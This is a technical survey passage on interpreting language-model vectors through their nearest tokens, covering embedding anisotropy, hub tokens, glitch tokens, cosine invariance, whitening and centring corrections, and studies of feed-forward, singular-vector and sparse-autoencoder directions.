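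Luisto's average cosine of 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2 therefore means that $\bar u$ has length 0.52, and that the average token has a cosine of 0.52 with the shared direction. The nearest token to a random direction in that model's 768 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.15, by the chance formula. But if a concept direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the shared direction, its cosine with the average token will be about 0.16, so a top score of 0.2 would be unremarkable.

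The token table's average, $m$, adds the same amount, $m\cdot d$, to every token's dot product with $d$, so it doesn't change a ranking by dot product. It does change a ranking by cosine, because cosine divides $m\cdot d$ by the length of each token's vector. A positive $m\cdot d$ raises the cosines of short vectors most, and a negative one lowers them most. The token table's mean therefore distorts only neighbour lists that use cosine or distance, while a mean inherited by the direction can dominate any neighbour list.

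Shravan measured the shared component in the input tables of six newer models:

| Model | Average cosine between tokens | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

He concludes from the last column that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as Llama. This is a mistake, or at least a misleading use of the word, because the length of the mean depends on the scale of the table. Multiplying every vector by 100 would make the mean 100 times as long without changing any angles. By average cosine, GPT-OSS-120B is less anisotropic than Llama, and the three largest models have little shared component in their input tables. A warning based on GPT-2 may barely apply to these models' input tables, although their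 activations and output tables could still be anisotropic.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

The older explanation of anisotropy blames rare tokens. During training, the model sees the true next token $y$, and the gradient of its error with respect to the output vector $u_i$ of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}=(p_i-\mathbb 1[i=y])\,h$$

where $h$ is the final state, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$, and the bracket is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent moves the true token's vector towards $h$ and every other vector away from it. A rare token is almost never the true one, so almost all of its updates push it away. If the final states have a direction in common, all the rare tokens drift the opposite way together. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes this as the "common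 enemies effect".

This can't be the full explanation, because the numbers in the bracketed term add up to zero over the vocabulary. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the output vectors therefore cancel, and their average stays where it started. But most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their updates relative to those of other tokens, and the updates no longer cancel. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) argues that this scaling, which uses the gradient's second moment, is one cause of anisotropic embeddings. Its modified optimiser improved the embeddings and, with enough training data, the model's performance.

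Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that the architecture is the cause. They measured the average cosine between activations in models that should be largely free of the rare-token problem. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes were at least as anisotropic as ordinary ones. In the speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the vision transformers had a substantial shared component in some layers, though MiT had almost none. Most convolutional networks, an older design for images, had little.

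Godey and colleagues also ran random inputs through a transformer layer with untrained weights, and the outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were. When they added a common vector to the inputs, the layer's attention became sharper, meaning it concentrated on fewer positions. In saved checkpoints of BERT, an older language model, the vectors that determine attention drifted along shared directions as attention sharpened during training. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that the drift is a way to produce it. They acknowledge that the evidence is a correlation, and the checkpoints come from one family of text models.

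The two explanations partly concern different vectors. The optimiser argument is about the token tables, while Godey and colleagues measured activations inside the network. So both could be right, and a model trained with a better optimiser could have a well-centred token table but still have lopsided activations.

Recent work suggests that "inherent" is too strong a word for the degree of anisotropy in transformers. Jorgensen and colleagues found a large shared component in GPT-J's residual stream but a much smaller one in Llama 2's. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that neither BERT nor Llama has isotropic word representations, but that further training of Llama raised or lowered the average similarity depending on the objective.

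Comparisons with state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention, give mixed results. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found the Pythia transformers significantly more anisotropic than state-space models, even though Pythia is less anisotropic than most transformers. But *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared the final states of Mamba, a state-space model, for ten unrelated sentences and found an average cosine of 0.9999. With Mamba's outputs averaged over each sentence instead, the average cosine was 0.453. Extreme anisotropy evidently doesn't require attention, and the choice of vector within one model can matter more than the architecture.

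In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed token embeddings through the later training checkpoints of several models and measured how far each token moved from its own average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, common tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in hidden words, the correlation was −0.2 for one size and 0.1 for another. They also found that training gradients concentrate on a few directions that can be extracted from the model's own activations, and argue that training keeps amplifying these directions. On this account, some anisotropy is useful because it concentrates the model on the dimensions that matter, so removing it all would be a mistake.

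Nobody has settled the cause, but anyone reading a neighbour list can measure the average cosine for its table and layer in a few seconds.

### Tokens that never come first

The shared mean raises or lowers most tokens' dot products together, but individual tokens can also be consistently favoured or excluded. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* tested this on GPT-J by drawing 3 million random directions and recording which of the 50,257 tokens had the largest dot product with each. If all tokens were equally likely to come first, each would do so about 60 times. The real tokens came first between 0 and 1,760 times each, compared with 16 to 146 times for random vectors used in their place.

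Small differences in length can produce a spread like this. A token needs a score about four standard deviations above average to come first, and the normal curve falls so steeply there that a vector 5 per cent longer than the others comes first more than twice as often. If the coordinates of the random vectors came from a normal distribution, their lengths would vary by about 1 per cent, with extremes near 5 per cent, enough to explain most of the range from 16 to 146. A vector 27 per cent longer than the rest would reach a count of about 1,700. Length here means the token's distance from the table's mean, because the mean adds the same amount to every dot product.

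In the same experiment, 510 tokens never came first. They included 85 of 133 known glitch tokens, which make a model behave erratically, such as by failing to repeat the token when asked. The best known is *SolidGoldMagikarp*, a Reddit username. The usual explanation is that these strings were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the text used to train the model, so training hardly changed their vectors. Such tokens are called undertrained.

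The post's proposed explanation for the missing first places is that these tokens lie inside the cloud formed by the others. More exactly, the cloud is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. If a token's vector $w_0$ lies in the hull of the others, it is a weighted average of them:

$$w_0=\sum_i\lambda_i w_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

For any direction $d$,

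$$w_0\cdot d=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(w_i\cdot d)\le\max_i\,(w_i\cdot d)$$

because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. Such a token can at best tie for first place. The converse also holds. If $w_0$ lies outside the hull of the others, a flat surface separates it from them, and the direction perpendicular to that surface puts $w_0$ first.

A token that comes first even once must therefore be outside the hull, but one that never comes first in 3 million directions could be outside it too. Suppose a token's vector is a fifth shorter than the others and otherwise unremarkable. It would come first about 0.6 times on average in 3 million random directions, so more likely than not it would never come first. Yet in its own direction it would easily come first, with a dot product of 0.8 (taking the others' length as 1) against roughly 0.07 for the best unrelated token. Even 3 million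 directions leave almost all of a 4,096-dimensional space unexplored. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, would settle the question for any particular token by searching for suitable weights $\lambda_i$.

The experiment also doesn't show that being inside the hull makes a token glitch. The other 48 known glitch tokens came first at least once, so they are outside the hull, and 425 of the tokens that never came first are not on the list of glitch tokens. A simpler explanation that fits the same numbers is that undertrained tokens tend to lie closer to the mean than others, which makes them less likely to have the highest dot product, whether or not it also puts them inside the hull.

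### Hubs

A token close to the mean ranks low by dot product but very high by Euclidean distance. If most tokens are at distance $R$ from the mean and unrelated tokens differ from it in perpendicular directions, the squared distance between two unrelated tokens is $2R^2$, but the squared distance from either one to a token at the mean is only $R^2$. The token at the mean is therefore closer to *gentle* than every word whose cosine with *gentle*, after centring, is below 0.5. It will appear in the neighbour lists of much of the vocabulary.

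Tokens that do this are called hubs. The $k$-occurrence of a token $x$, written $N_k(x)$, is the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. When the tokens are compared with each other, $N_k$ averages exactly $k$. Nielsen and colleagues set $k=10$ and counted a token as a hub if its $k$-occurrence was at least 100. They compared the vectors in the unembedding matrices of five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their hub counts for Euclidean distance and for Euclidean distance after scaling every vector to length 1, which ranks neighbours exactly as cosine does.

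| Model | Hubs by distance | Largest $N_{10}$ | Hubs by cosine | Largest $N_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 219 | 7,010 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo | 182 | 16,758 | 2 | 153 |
| Llama 3 | 154 | 75,630 | 157 | 9,633 |
| OPT | 121 | 49,567 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Mistral | 92 | 15,492 | 42 | 5,908 |

One token in OPT's vocabulary of about 50,000 was a hub, among the ten nearest neighbours of nearly all the others. With cosine similarity, the largest hub in every model was a near neighbour of fewer tokens, but the problem disappeared only in OLMo.

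Most of the hubs are junk. OPT's include its padding marker, control characters and *madeupword0000*, Pythia's are mainly line breaks followed by long runs of spaces, and Llama's are strings of code punctuation and block symbols. OLMo's are *remn*, *glimp*, *supernat*, *taxp* and *careg*, which are well-formed pieces of words but have no clear reason to be near thousands of unrelated tokens. Nielsen and colleagues report that a hub's $k$-occurrence doesn't correlate with its frequency in text. That is true of most of their comparisons, but some correlations are clearly negative, such as −0.45 for Mistral with Euclidean distance, where rarer hubs tend to have higher $k$-occurrence.

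The standard explanation for hubs is concentration of distances. In high dimensions, points are all nearly the same distance apart, so a point slightly nearer the centre than the rest becomes a neighbour of everything. Pythia and OPT fit this account, since no two of their tokens are very close together. In OLMo, Mistral and Llama, however, the distances between tokens range down to zero, and these models also have junk hubs when neighbours are ranked by distance. Nielsen and colleagues leave the reason open. Groups of undertrained tokens may have almost the same vector, which would produce the tiny distances and put several hubs in the same place.

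The model compares its final state with the vocabulary, rather than comparing tokens with each other in this way. Nielsen and colleagues found a different kind of hub in that comparison. They gave each model 50,000 snippets of 20 words from each of three text collections and counted how often each token was among the ten most probable continuations. All the models had around 500 hubs per collection, and the largest appeared in the top ten for more than a fifth of the snippets. They were tokens such as *the*, *and*, the comma and the line break.

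These hubs are useful because common tokens often come next. When Pythia's first choice was a hub, it was correct 39 per cent of the time on one collection, compared with 28 per cent for other first choices. The hubs also vary with the text. Their $k$-occurrence in that collection correlated at 0.71 with word frequencies from the same collection, but at only 0.25 with those from a collection of novels. Across the models, the correlation with frequencies from the matching text was at least 0.63.

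The meaning of a common word in a neighbour list therefore depends on which vector produced the list. *The* may be a sensible prediction if the vector is a final state, but if it is a concept direction, we learn almost nothing about the concept from a token that also appears in the lists of many unrelated directions, whether that token is *the* or *madeupword0000*.

### Why predictions don't fix the cosines

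Training rewards a model for its predictions, and two models can make identical predictions with very different angles between their token vectors. The probability of token $i$ given final state $h$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i\cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot h}}$$

Now add the same vector $c$ to every row of the unembedding matrix. Each score becomes $u_i\cdot h+c\cdot h$. The extra term is the same for all tokens, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number and cancels. The cosines can change completely, as two tokens in two dimensions show:

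| Added vector $c$ | Token A | Token B | Cosine of A and B | Score of A minus score of B, for $h=(2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 1 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 1 |

The shared mean of an output table is therefore arbitrary as far as predictions go. Subtracting it removes this freedom, but there is another. Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace each $u_i$ by $Au_i$ and replace each final state $h$ by $A^{-\top}h$ (the inverse transpose of $A$ applied to $h$). Then

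$$(Au_i)\cdot(A^{-\top}h)=u_i^\top A^\top A^{-\top}h=u_i\cdot h$$

and all predictions stay the same. If $A$ stretches the first coordinate by a factor of ten, the perpendicular vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ become $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.98. Elhage and colleagues' observation about rotating the residual stream is the special case where $A$ is a rotation, which happens to preserve angles. Most choices of $A$ don't.

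This is a reason to use the dot product for output lists. If $d$ is a direction in the final residual stream, it changes in the same way as $h$, so the change of coordinates leaves $u_i\cdot d$ unchanged, and adding $c$ shifts every token's score equally. The dot-product ranking is therefore the same in all these equivalent versions of the model, while the cosine ranking usually differs between them.

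Cosines in a trained model can still be meaningful. The optimiser and the starting weights favour some versions over others, and the agreement with human ratings that Kozlowski and colleagues found shows that the angles in a real table carry information. There is also less freedom in practice, because changing the output table of a tied model changes its inputs too, and the final rescaling step in most models doesn't commute with an arbitrary $A$. The result shows only that accurate predictions don't guarantee meaningful cosines, so each model's cosines need checking.

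### Corrections and what they can destroy

When researchers centre a direction built from activations, the result depends on which average they subtract. Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the average over general web text, which left in whatever distinguishes a story from a web page. Subtracting the average over all three genres would have removed that too. If the reference text contains the concept throughout, centring removes the concept itself. For example, centring a direction for English text on English text leaves little of it. For the token table, an ordinary average gives *madeupword0000* the same weight as *the*, so a large block of unused tokens can pull the mean towards itself.

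Centring can also make undertrained tokens more prominent. If a token's vector is near the mean, subtracting the mean leaves a very short vector that is mostly noise. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this vector can rank as high as those of real words.

Removing top components goes further. Mu and Viswanath proposed it in 2018 for older word embeddings, and Shravan summarises the method as subtracting the mean and then deleting the few directions along which the vectors vary most. With $a_1,\dots,a_D$ as those directions, each of length 1, the new vector is

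$$w'=w-m-\sum_{j=1}^{D}\big(a_j\cdot(w-m)\big)\,a_j$$

The top directions are deleted because they mainly encode word frequency, and deleting them improved those embeddings' performance on other tasks. But a concept that correlates with frequency, as formality plausibly does, will lose part of its direction too. Bernas and colleagues note that the top directions may also reflect syntax, in which case deleting them could break up clusters like the verbs in one of Marks's random lists. This would help someone looking for meaning, but it would remove information that someone studying grammar needs.

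Whitening rescales every direction so that the token vectors vary equally along all of them. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how much they vary along each direction, the whitened vector is

$$\tilde w=\Sigma^{-1/2}(w-m)$$

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, arrived at this by requiring concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, to be perpendicular. Under some assumptions, this requirement leads to what they call the causal inner product, which multiplies two output-side vectors as $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}y$ and is the same as an ordinary dot product after whitening.

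Whitening also answers the invariance argument. Replacing every $w$ by $Aw$ turns $\Sigma$ into $A\Sigma A^\top$, and

$$(Ax)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Ay)=x^\top\Sigma^{-1}y$$

so the whitened cosines are the same in every equivalent version of the output table. It is easy to apply it wrongly, though. A direction from the residual stream changes in the opposite way to a token vector, so it needs multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, not $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. When both are treated correctly, their dot product is the ordinary one with the centred token vector, and whitening affects the ranking only by dividing each score by the token's whitened length.

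But whitening amplifies the directions along which tokens vary least. If the tokens' spread along one direction is a hundredth of their spread along another, whitening makes the two equal, even if the first contains only noise. It also weakens the broad differences that made some clusters easy to see. Researchers have to measure whether the result agrees better with human judgement. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* warns more generally that fixating on isotropy can destroy native features of the space.

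Hub correction lowers the scores of tokens that are close to everything. Nielsen and colleagues list about ten methods, and recommend using one whenever researchers compare vocabulary items with each other, but they didn't test any themselves. One of them, cross-domain similarity local scaling, can be adapted to rank tokens against a direction $d$ by

$$2\cos(w,d)-r(w)$$

where $r(w)$ is the average cosine between the token and the $k$ closest members of a large reference set of directions. A token that scores highly against many directions has a large $r(w)$ and drops down the list. So does a general word such as *good* if the reference set contains many directions that really involve it, which makes the choice of reference set important. Applied to next-token predictions, hub correction would demote the common words that the model is right to predict.

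Filtering removes suspect tokens before ranking. Special markers and rows that correspond to no token, such as the 143 in GPT-J, can be removed without loss. Undertrained tokens are harder to identify. Candidates include tokens that never occur in a large text sample and tokens whose vectors are unusually close to the mean or to the vectors of tokens known to be unused. A frequency filter will also remove rare names, technical terms and words from languages that the sample barely covers. A direction for one of those subjects may then have no suitable neighbours left. A filter that keeps only dictionary words would remove OLMo's junk hubs *remn* and *glimp*, but it would also remove *sorce* and *exhilar*, two of the tokens that identified the genres in GPT-2 XL.

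## Directions whose nearest tokens do make sense

Many directions have nearest tokens that make sense without any correction, and researchers have been counting such directions since 2022. The first counts used directions stored in the model's weights, starting with the feed-forward layers.

### Feed-forward value vectors

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Leaving out some constants, it computes

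$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are fixed weights called keys and values. The text affects only how strongly the layer adds each value vector. So when the strength is positive, $v_i$ promotes tokens in the same order for every text, and we can read that order without running the model.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Mor Geva and colleagues sampled 280 value vectors, ten per layer, from the smallest GPT-2 and from WikiLM. Graduate students in natural language processing looked at the top 30 tokens for each vector and searched for patterns shared by at least four of them. They described each pattern and classified it as semantic, syntactic or, for WikiLM only, names, taking 8.5 minutes per vector on average. One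 readable list from GPT-2 contained *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers*, *bar* and *sushi*, and another contained *which*, *whose*, *whom* and *where*.

The chance level for this task came from random vectors, as described earlier. Geva and colleagues also tested whole layer outputs, which are sums of thousands of value vectors. The table gives the share of top tokens that the students tied to a pattern:

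| Vectors | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole layer outputs, ignoring patterns of stopwords and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Whole layer outputs, all patterns | 46% | 39.4% |

Apart from very common words and punctuation, the whole outputs were no more readable than random vectors, while their parts were two to three times as readable as random vectors. A sum of meaningful directions can therefore have a meaningless list of nearest tokens.

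These figures don't measure the share of value vectors with a coherent list. Four related tokens out of 30 count as a pattern, so a list could contain a pattern and still look like a jumble. Value vectors averaged 1.1 patterns in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, compared with about 0.5 for random vectors. All the patterns in WikiLM's random vectors were names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. This fits the earlier argument that only large groups of similar tokens are likely to fill a random direction's list.

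The students may also have missed patterns. They saw isolated words and fragments, and Geva and colleagues point out that some patterns, such as European villages near rivers, take outside knowledge to spot.

### Reading the other weights

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the method to every kind of weight in a transformer, mostly using GPT-2 medium. For an attention head, they formed a single matrix $W$ from the matrices that read from one position and write to another. The number $e_a^\top W e_b$ estimates how much attending to token $a$ promotes token $b$. The top 50 pairs for some heads were about gender, geography or parts of words. But they chose these heads by hand from the model's 384, so the examples don't show how common such heads are.

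They also compared keys with values. A key's nearest tokens suggest which inputs activate it, and the matching value's nearest tokens suggest which outputs it promotes. In about 5 per cent of key–value pairs, the key's 100 nearest tokens and the value's 100 nearest tokens overlapped by at least 15 per cent, often on a topic such as months or organs. Two random sets of 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would share 0.2 tokens on average, so chance can't explain this much overlap, although hubs could explain some of it. The published examples are a random sample of the 5 per cent, not of all pairs.

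They also tested the token lists without a human reader. They ran the model on 60 film reviews and took the top 100 tokens for the residual stream after each layer. They counted how many of these also appeared in the top-100 lists of the weight vectors most active in that layer. The overlap was larger than when they substituted a residual-stream vector from elsewhere, so the lists contain some information about what a layer is doing, even where a person would see no pattern.

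Dar and colleagues got particularly readable lists from changes in weights. They trained the last three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then subtracted the old weights from the new. The nearest tokens to the differences included *amazing*, *masterpiece* and *incompetence*. Subtraction probably helped by removing what the two versions had in common, as it does for directions built from activations. The lists were less readable for the feed-forward values and the attention output weights. These write directly to the residual stream, so we might have expected them to be the easiest to read. Dar and colleagues call the result curious but don't explain it.

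### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition of a matrix $M$ is the sum

$$M=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

where $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is an output direction and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection between them. In 2022, two researchers applied this to GPT-2's attention heads and feed-forward layers and listed the nearest tokens to each singular vector. A head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium had separate singular vectors for frost, rain and dogs, among other subjects. The first singular vector of a matrix was usually less interesting, with the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other.

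They judged 960 singular vectors by hand, 40 from the input matrix of each of GPT-2 medium's 24 feed-forward layers. A vector counted as readable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its tokens fitted one theme. This is a much stricter standard than four tokens in 30, but the judgements were quick, at about three a minute. The readable share rose with depth, from less than half in the first five or so layers to about 70 to 80 per cent in the later ones.

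They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 singular vectors of each feed-forward matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check each label. GPT-3 found 70 to 80 per cent readable in all three. It also tended to invent themes for unrelated words, which the second prompt only partly corrected. Human readers had found vectors with small singular values harder to read, but GPT-3's results didn't show this pattern. The researchers saw no themes in lists from random matrices, but they gave no count. We can't tell how much of the 70 to 80 per cent to believe without knowing how often GPT-3 found a theme in a random list.

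A separate objection is that singular vectors with nearly equal singular values are unstable. If $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=\sigma$, we can rotate both pairs by any angle $\theta$,

$$v_1'=\cos\theta\,v_1+\sin\theta\,v_2,\qquad v_2'=-\sin\theta\,v_1+\cos\theta\,v_2$$

and do the same to $u_1$ and $u_2$, without changing the matrix:

$$\sigma\,(u_1v_1^\top+u_2v_2^\top)=\sigma\,(u_1'v_1'^\top+u_2'v_2'^\top)$$

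The matrix determines the plane that contains the two vectors, but not the vectors themselves. If the singular values differ slightly, a small change to the matrix can still rotate the vectors a long way. For a change of size $\varepsilon$ that links the two parts symmetrically,

$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sigma_1-\sigma_2}$$

With singular values of 10 and 9.9, a change of 0.05 rotates the vectors by 22.5 degrees, enough to mix their neighbour lists noticeably. With values of 10 and 9, the same change rotates them by less than 3 degrees. Each attention head in GPT-2 medium has 64 singular values, and many of these may be close together.

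A readable list can still be meaningful when the singular vectors are unstable, because the plane or larger subspace they span is a property of the trained weights. But the instability weakens the claim that the model uses each singular vector as a separate unit. Many of the heads handled one broad subject, such as writing and publishing, and most mixtures of vectors about publishing would probably still produce words about publishing. Rotating the vectors at random within such a group and reading the new lists would test this.

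Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, used random rotation to test a related claim. They studied the matrices that determine where attention heads look. The attention score between residual-stream vectors $r$ and $s$ splits into one term per singular value:

$$\sum_k (r\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot s)$$

Researchers ran Pythia-160M on a task where it must work out which of two named people received something. In the heads known to matter for the task, one to four terms of the singular value decomposition typically accounted for a head's extra attention to a token. This concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors. Large singular values don't explain it either, because the biggest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values. So at least some singular vectors in these heads are not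 arbitrary.

In a toy model whose features the researchers could observe directly, singular vectors lined up with the features. They leave it to others to examine features directly in real language models, and acknowledge that some singular vectors in those models may instead follow directions that many features share.

Their result doesn't imply that these vectors have readable neighbour lists. The 2022 researchers had much less success with this kind of attention matrix than with the others. Listing tokens only for the largest singular values would also miss many of the vectors that mattered in Pythia.

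Other recent work relies on singular vectors in different ways:

- Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, pair the singular vectors of feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 models, so that one detects an input pattern and the other describes its effect on the output.
- *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes the unembedding matrix itself. A singular direction's dot products with all the token vectors are then, apart from a scale factor, one column of the decomposition, so the neighbour lists need no further calculation.
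- *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) doesn't use token lists. It searches five million tokens of text for the passages that most activate each end of a singular vector, and an automatic labeller writes a description from the top 16.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse-autoencoder feature has two directions. Its encoder vector determines which activations switch the feature on, and its decoder vector is what the feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared encoder vectors with the input table and decoder vectors with the output table. They used two Gemma-2 models, which have tied tables, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate ones.

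They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores were concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens. One feature in Gemma-2-9B that passed had *freezer*, *refrigeration*, *ice*, *chilled* and *coldest* among its top tokens. Another had *your* in several languages and with different capitalization.

| Model | Decoder and output table | Encoder and input table |
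|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24% on average, highest in early and late layers | Similar pattern |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26% on average, highest in early and late layers | Similar pattern |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Near zero in early layers, over 50% in the last | High in early layers, negligible after the first third |

The percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each decoder cutoff at the median value for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each test by definition. The share of that layer's features passing all three tests would be one in eight if the tests were independent and one half if they were equivalent. The differences between layers are more informative. When Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the decoder results ranked the layers in almost the same order, with a correlation of at least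 0.95.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct classified thousands of the features without access to the tests' results, and its classifications closely matched them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.83. But Liu and Deng compared semantic features with other features from the same autoencoder, not with random directions, so their figures don't show how often a list would pass the tests by chance. The spelling test also favours features for one word in many forms over features for a topic whose words are spelled differently.

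They checked that the token lists correspond to effects on the output by removing 100 semantic features per layer, one at a time. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a non-semantic feature of similar size did. This is strong evidence that the lists predict a real effect, but the selection tests made the result likely because they favour features with unusually high scores for a few tokens.

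The Llama results show why the choice of table matters. Someone who compared all the features with only the output table would conclude that the early layers had almost no readable features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) recommends the output table, after finding that token lists from it led to better descriptions than those from the input table. But that comparison combined features from different layers and covered only 140 features in three models, so the input table could still be better for early layers.

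Some features are closely tied to a single token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared each feature's decoder vector with the embedding of the token that activated it most. The average cosine was 0.674 for single-token features and 0.392 for features that respond to several unrelated things, which means the token's direction accounts for about 45 and 15 per cent of the decoder vector's squared length. Both cosines are far above the chance levels calculated earlier, but they were lower in deeper layers. For 89 per cent of the single-token features, the token that activated the feature was also the one it promoted most.

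Common words with long output vectors can still spoil these lists. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a fix based on mutual information, which favours tokens that score highly for the feature in question but not for most others. This resembles the hub corrections described earlier, and its results also depend on which other features are in the comparison.

### Axes between opposites

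The studies described so far tested whether somebody could find a theme in a list. Kozlowski and colleagues instead chose the theme first and tested whether words lay in the right order along it. They used the 28 directions described earlier, which they built in Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

The human ratings came from an existing survey of 360 words on 40 scales, in which an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 words that were not single tokens in the models. They also dropped 12 scales that were near-duplicates, had ratings that varied too much (as for liberal–conservative) or had too few pairs of opposites. They then computed each remaining word's cosine with each direction and correlated the cosines with the ratings.

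They found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 in Gemma-3 and a similar but somewhat weaker pattern in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. A direction unrelated to the ratings would typically have a correlation within about 0.06 of zero over 301 words, so chance doesn't plausibly explain even a correlation of 0.3.

A direction could still correlate with a scale for the wrong reason. People tend to rate kind things as good and healthy too, so a general good–bad direction would probably correlate with kind–cruel ratings. In the models, three dimensions together accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation across all 28 directions. Testing the kind–cruel direction against ratings for the other 27 scales would show how much of its correlation is specific to kindness. Some of the rated words, such as *slow* and *calm*, also name the ends of scales and were probably seed words,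 which would raise the correlations for those scales.

When Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test after whitening the embeddings, the average correlation fell by about 20 per cent. They argue that related scales overlap in people's judgement, and that whitening removes this overlap from the vectors. As support, they found that pairs of scales that correlated more strongly in the survey tended to have a higher cosine between their directions in the 12-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.76. The noise that whitening amplifies could also account for part of the fall.

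This evidence concerns a graded ranking of chosen words, not a top ten. To see how far apart the two can be, suppose scores and ratings each follow a normal curve. We can then estimate how people would rate the ten highest-scoring of the 301 words:

| Correlation with ratings | Average rating of the top ten, in standard deviations above the mean | Words in the top ten rated below average |
|---|---|---|
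| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | fewer than 1 |

So even when the search covers only suitable words, two or three of the ten words nearest to a direction with a correlation of 0.3 are from the wrong half of the scale.

Related words are much less likely to come out on top in a search of the whole vocabulary than in the 301-word test. Gemma-3 has about 262,000 tokens, roughly 870 for every word in the test, including fragments, code and words from many languages. To make the top ten by chance, a token has to score about four standard deviations above average, while the highest of 301 typical words would score only about 2.9 above. Unless the concept accounts for an unusually large part of their vectors, *gentle* and *generous* could both score well on a kindness direction and still rank below dozens of unrelated tokens.

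The seed words are an exception, because the direction contains their vectors. If the 20 seed vectors for a scale were perpendicular and equally long, each of the ten positive ones would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{20}\approx0.22$ with the finished direction, compared with a highest score of about 0.14 expected by chance in the smallest Gemma-3. A top ten made up of seed words and their spelling variants would therefore look excellent but be almost no evidence that the direction is meaningful, since ten random words would also appear at the top of a direction built from them. With those words removed, the tokens nearest to a valid direction could still look unrelated to its concept.

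### What the readable directions have in common

Readable directions tend to come from parts of the model that are close to a token table. These are the later layers for the output table, as both the GPT-2 singular vectors and Llama's decoder vectors show, and the early layers for the input table. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the main limitation of reading vectors through the unembedding matrix is that it assumes vectors inside the model use the same space as the output vocabulary. Researchers sometimes choose layers where this assumption is likely to hold. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) selected two layers each in Gemma and Llama for this reason, so its results may not apply to the rest of those models. But Geva and colleagues found a substantial share of readable tokens in every layer of both their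 models.

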